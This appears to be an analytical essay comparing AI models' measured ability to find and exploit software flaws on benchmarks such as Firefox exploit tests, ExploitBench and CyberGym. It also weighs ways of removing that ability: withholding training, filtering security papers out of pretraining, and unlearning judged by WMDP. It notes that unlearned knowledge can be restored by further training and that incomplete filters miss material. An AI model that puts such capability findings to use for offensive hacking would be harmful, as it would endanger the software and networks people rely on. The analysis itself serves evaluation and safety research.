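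Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.8 contradict each other. The Opus 4.8 card gives 61.5% as the share of targets on which the model failed to score, but the Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 cards give 61.5% as Opus 4.8's success rate. The Opus 5 card lists its success rate as 38.5%. Anthropic evidently swapped successes and failures in some of the cards. The higher success rate looks more likely, because Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 scored on 54.5% of targets, and Sonnet 5 is a less capable model that did worse than Opus 4.8 on every other security test in the Sonnet 5 card. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor's rate by 18 percentage points if the higher figure is right, or by 41 if the lower one is.

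The Firefox test, in which a model starts from crashes that Opus 4.6 found, gives stronger evidence of a gap in exploitation. Opus 5 wrote full exploits in 131 of 250 trials and Mythos 5 in 221. Nearly all of the difference arose late in the attack. Both models gained control of a processor register, an intermediate step, in about 90% of trials. After reaching that step, Mythos 5 completed 98% of its attacks, Opus 5 60%, and Opus 4.8 13%. Anthropic describes this result, too, as showing that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities, which is odd because the test supplies the crashes.

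ExploitBench, the test on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, shows a smaller gap. In 410 attempts each, Mythos 5 ran code of its choice 132 times, Opus 5 did so 99 times, and Opus 4.8 did so twice.

### What else differs between the models

The score difference between Anthropic's Opus 5 and Mythos 5 does not measure what practice on security tasks added, because the two models are not identical apart from that practice.

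Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 may not have been trained specifically to find and exploit vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these abilities, yet it wrote full Firefox exploits in 70.8% of trials, far more than Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. If Mythos 5 had no targeted training either, something else must explain its lead over Opus 5, possibly its size. Anthropic sells Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, which suggests that Opus 5 is smaller, but the company hasn't disclosed the size of either model.

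The models' training data may also differ. Opus 5's runs to May 2026, three months after Mozilla fixed the flaws in the Firefox test, so it could include text about those flaws and about Mythos Preview's methods, which Anthropic described in April. Some of the rise from 8.8% to 52.4% could come from newer text about exploits. Text generated by other models could also pass on security knowledge.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 seem to be about equal in general ability. Anthropic combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index, on which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scores 130. In the system card for a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic puts Opus 5 at 160.73 and Mythos 5 at 159.46, each well within the other's margin of error. Opus 5's weakness in exploitation is therefore fairly specific to that skill.

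The weakness appeared in only some kinds of attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated company networks and judged it about as capable as both Mythos models. On a network called "The Last Ones", it completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts. On a network with basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model. These networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker can get through them without inventing a browser exploit. The institute warns that they are small and have no active defenders. CyScenarioBench, which also tests long attacks but uses scenarios written from scratch, did show a gap, though Anthropic used only nine of its challenges.

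### An attempt to lower one ability

Anthropic tried to reduce cyber abilities more directly in Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. ITPro quotes the company as saying that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning that it tried to lower the model's cyber abilities without lowering its other abilities. Anthropic did not publish the method or its measured effect, so the experiment could have involved one or more of the three interventions.

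The scores show little reduction. Opus 4.7 reproduced 73.1% of the known flaws in the CyberGym benchmark, compared with 73.8% for Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's launch chart. Opus 4.6 had earlier scored 67%, presumably because Anthropic had run the test differently, so a difference of less than one point means little. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, also judged the two models similar in this area.

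Meanwhile, Opus 4.7 became much better at other things. The Decoder describes a big leap in coding and a rise from 57.1% to 80.6% on a test of reasoning about documents. The experiment may have kept security ability flat while the model's other abilities improved, or it may have done nothing and security ability happened not to rise. The only way to tell is to compare the model with a second Opus 4.7 trained without the experiment, and if Anthropic has one, it hasn't published the scores.

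Opus 4.8 then improved on most of the tests. It scored 78.8% on CyberGym and wrote full Firefox exploits in 8.8% of trials, up from 1.2%. On OSS-Fuzz the two models were roughly equal, though Opus 4.7 had the better top results, with three targets at the second-highest grade. If the experiment did hold Opus 4.7 back, one ordinary upgrade was enough to outweigh the effect.

### Filtering security papers

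Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, removed security documents before pretraining. They trained models of 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. For one set of models, they added about 40 million tokens from each of four special subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. For the others, they added at most one of these subjects. The cybersecurity documents were research papers.

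Models this small can't find flaws in real software, so the researchers measured how well they predicted unseen text on each subject and expressed the result as a compute ratio. Suppose an unfiltered model trains for 100,000 steps, and a fully trained filtered model predicts security papers only as well as the unfiltered one did after 60,000. The filtered model's ratio for security is then 0.6. If filtering had no effect, the ratio would be 1.

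The filtered models averaged 0.99 on general text and code, so they lost almost nothing there, but they did clearly worse on the subjects they had not seen. The researchers repeated the experiment with models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The loss on the unseen subjects grew with model size, while performance on the retained subjects stayed close to normal. The researchers suggest that a small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can pick up anywhere, and that a larger one learns more that is specific to each subject.

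They also tested how easily someone could restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on about half a million tokens from a removed subject. The filtered models resisted this fairly well, but a model trained on all the material and then put through unlearning mostly regained the knowledge.

Filtering worked less well when the researchers labelled only half of the documents by subject, because a filter can't remove a security paper that isn't labelled as one. The average ratio for the unwanted subjects rose to 0.85. An alternative method, which adds a small module to the network for each subject, held the ratio to 0.60. A security document always changes the security module but changes the shared part of the network only about half the time, so most of the security knowledge collects in the module. The developer can then switch the module off for the public and on for vetted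 defenders. Once the module has specialized, it also seems to absorb much of what the model learns from unlabelled security papers.

The experiment has two large gaps as a test of whether models can find flaws. First, the researchers removed a collection of academic papers but did not search the web text and code for advisories or exploits, so even the filtered models may have read some. Second, predicting the words of a security paper is a very different task from finding a missing length check. When the researchers switched off a module, the models mainly got worse at predicting a small number of specialist words. This suggests they had lost terms and facts, but it is little evidence of how they would reason over code. Roland and colleagues warn that cleanly separating a dangerous ability from a useful one may be impossible where the two overlap heavily.

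A different kind of filter removes flawed code but keeps documents about flaws. *Taught by the Flawed* (2025) used a static analyser to remove insecure functions from one of two collections of functions, then trained a small model on each. The model trained on the cleaned collection wrote slightly safer code, and about as much of its code was correct as the other model's. But both models were poor at programming, so the result is weak evidence either way.

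### A quiz about hacking

Most experiments on unlearning security knowledge measure success with WMDP, a 2024 set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. *ICCU* (2026) counts 1,987 cybersecurity questions in the set, and the rest cover biology and chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Researchers usually check for side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 school and professional subjects.

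By this standard, unlearning can look nearly perfect. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the security questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. The model lost more than 90% of its margin above guessing on the security questions and less than 3% on MMLU. Two of the methods compared in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) also brought scores on hazardous knowledge close to guessing, but they lowered MMLU scores substantially.

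The quiz is a poor guide to what agents can do. Some of its questions are harmless: when the researchers behind *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) rated 128 of them by hand, they judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. One asks which command changes a file's permissions, which anyone who runs a server needs to know. They calculated that a model with an original score of 58% should fall only to

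(108 × 25% + 20 × 58%) / 128 ≈ 30%

if it forgot everything dangerous and kept the rest. For a model that started at 43.10%, the same sum gives about 28%. A score of 26.47% therefore hints that the model has lost some harmless knowledge as well.

The quiz also doesn't match the documents that come with it, which researchers use as the material to unlearn. *SHRED* (2026) checks whether any word of seven or more letters from each correct answer appears anywhere in those documents. One did for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the security ones, and many of the matches were coincidences. The length limit excluded most command names, which would lower the security figure. Yet unlearning from these documents can reduce the security score almost to the level of guessing. If the documents don't contain most of the answers, the method is probably teaching the model to do badly on the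 whole topic rather than deleting particular facts.

The larger problem is that the questions test recall. A model could fail them all and still see that a 40-byte nickname doesn't fit in 16 bytes, because both numbers are in the source code, or it could answer them all and be unable to run a debugger. The tests of side effects have the same limitation. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) adds tests of truthfulness and school mathematics to MMLU, but none of these involves writing a program or finding a mistake in one. Unlearning papers, including *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), were still reporting WMDP and MMLU scores in November 2026.

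A better experiment would apply the unlearning to a model that can already find flaws, then test how well it repairs ordinary bugs and finds flaws in unfamiliar programs, with an oracle checking the results. Filtering is harder to test this way because someone would have to pretrain a second model of the same ability from scratch. At 5 billion parameters, neither the filtered nor the unfiltered model would find many flaws, so comparing them would show no difference even if stronger models needed exploit text.

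### Is finding flaws just debugging?

One position is that removing the ability to find flaws necessarily damages the ability to program. A programmer fixing a server that crashes on long nicknames has to notice the same missing check as an attacker looking for a way in. Anthropic's announcement of Opus 5 describes the model tracing a bug in a popular package manager to its cause, then fixing a case that the community's patch had missed. Variant analysis also finds new vulnerabilities by working out what a patch missed. According to Fortune (2026), the abilities that let companies find and fix flaws also let attackers find them first.

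The scores fit this fairly well. Opus 5 more than doubled Opus 4.8's result on a coding benchmark, and its rate of finding crashes also rose, although Anthropic had avoided training it on cyber tasks. In an internal Anthropic test that is close to pure debugging, models diagnose engineering problems that staff have already solved. Opus 5 scored highest, ahead of Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5, even though it trailed in exploitation. On OSS-Fuzz, it found crashes about as often as Mythos 5.

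Anthropic lets anyone use Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code because it considers finding bugs a core part of writing secure software. It blocks looking for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which it considers more typical of attackers, and it blocks writing exploits.

Still, hunting for vulnerabilities differs from debugging, which usually starts with a failure and works back to its cause. A person looking for vulnerabilities has to imagine a failure that nobody has seen, caused by an input that no honest user would send. Security scores also don't always improve along with other abilities. Opus 4.7 became a much better programmer than Opus 4.6 without doing better on CyberGym. Sonnet 5 fell to 52.7% on CyberGym from Sonnet 4.6's 65.2%, though it crashed far more programs on OSS-Fuzz (54.5% of targets, up from 31.6%). Since the scores moved in opposite directions on two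 tests of closely related skills, neither test is a precise measure of the ability to find flaws.

The overlap between debugging and finding flaws is also a better argument against some interventions than others. Roland and colleagues' filtered models lost almost nothing on ordinary code, so removing security documents doesn't have to make a model a worse programmer. Programming ability is at risk when a developer keeps intervening until the model can no longer find flaws at all. If finding flaws is mostly debugging, deleting advisories would do little harm to coding and would also leave most of the ability to find flaws in place.

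### What the exploit gap is worth

The opposing view is that withholding training still limits ability, because Opus 5 is much worse than Mythos 5 at the step that does the damage. SecurityWeek notes that Anthropic presents this gap as deliberate. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi writes that Opus 5 had almost as many partial successes on Firefox as Mythos 5 but improved only about half as much in full successes. thezvi also notes that on ExploitGym, a test with 898 known flaws that Anthropic ran in a slightly smaller version, Opus 5 stayed close to Mythos 5 with a two-hour limit but fell behind with a six-hour limit.

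Targeted practice is a natural explanation for the remaining difference, since general ability and crash-finding are about equal. Practice should help with long exploits, where one wrong step near the end wastes all the earlier work. But Anthropic has not said that Mythos 5 had such practice, and Mythos Preview's results are hard to reconcile with this explanation.

The gap is also closing. By July, Opus 5 had passed Mythos Preview's April score on ExploitBench, though it was still behind on full Firefox exploits. Anthropic reports the same policy of withholding training on cyber tasks for Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Their rates of full Firefox exploits were 8.8%, zero and 52.4%, so the policy doesn't explain the differences between them. Withholding this training may delay these abilities in a developer's ordinary models by some months, or not at all.

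Opus 4.8 was presumably trained on about as much text about exploits as any model of its time, yet it produced full exploits in only 8.8% of its Firefox trials. Training on such text is therefore not enough for a model to write exploits reliably. The comparison can't show whether it is necessary, because all of the models were trained on it.

### What removal can still take away

Filtering could most clearly remove a model's memory of particular exploits. Mythos Preview referred to published walkthroughs when it attacked some known Linux flaws, and a model that had never read them would have to work out the attack again from the patch. The strongest models can often do this. In ExploitBench, which gives models the patch but no exploit, Opus 5 succeeded in about a quarter of its attempts and Opus 4.8 in 2 of 410. For a model at Opus 4.8's level, remembering a public exploit may be the only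 practical way to attack a browser, so filtering would reduce the ability of weak models more than that of strong ones. It would matter most for a small model run without internet access, because the model couldn't look up the exploit.

A filter could also remove the knowledge of which old versions of a program have which flaws. On a badly maintained network, an agent that recognizes a vulnerable version number doesn't have to search for a flaw. The institute's simulated networks include such outdated software, but they also contain reused passwords, which a model can try elsewhere without having trained on exploit text.

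Keeping specialist techniques, such as ways to escape a browser's sandbox, out of training is more useful, though an attacker could supply them in the prompt.

In practice, it is hard to find all the security material. Advisories and contest write-ups are easy to recognize, but much of what is known about flaws is in ordinary software projects, in commit messages that explain a fix, comments that warn about a length, or tests that send an overlong nickname to make sure an old crash hasn't returned. Roland and colleagues' filter lost most of its effect when it missed half of the documents. A filter strict enough to catch the material in software projects would also delete much of the text from which a model learns how programmers fix their mistakes.
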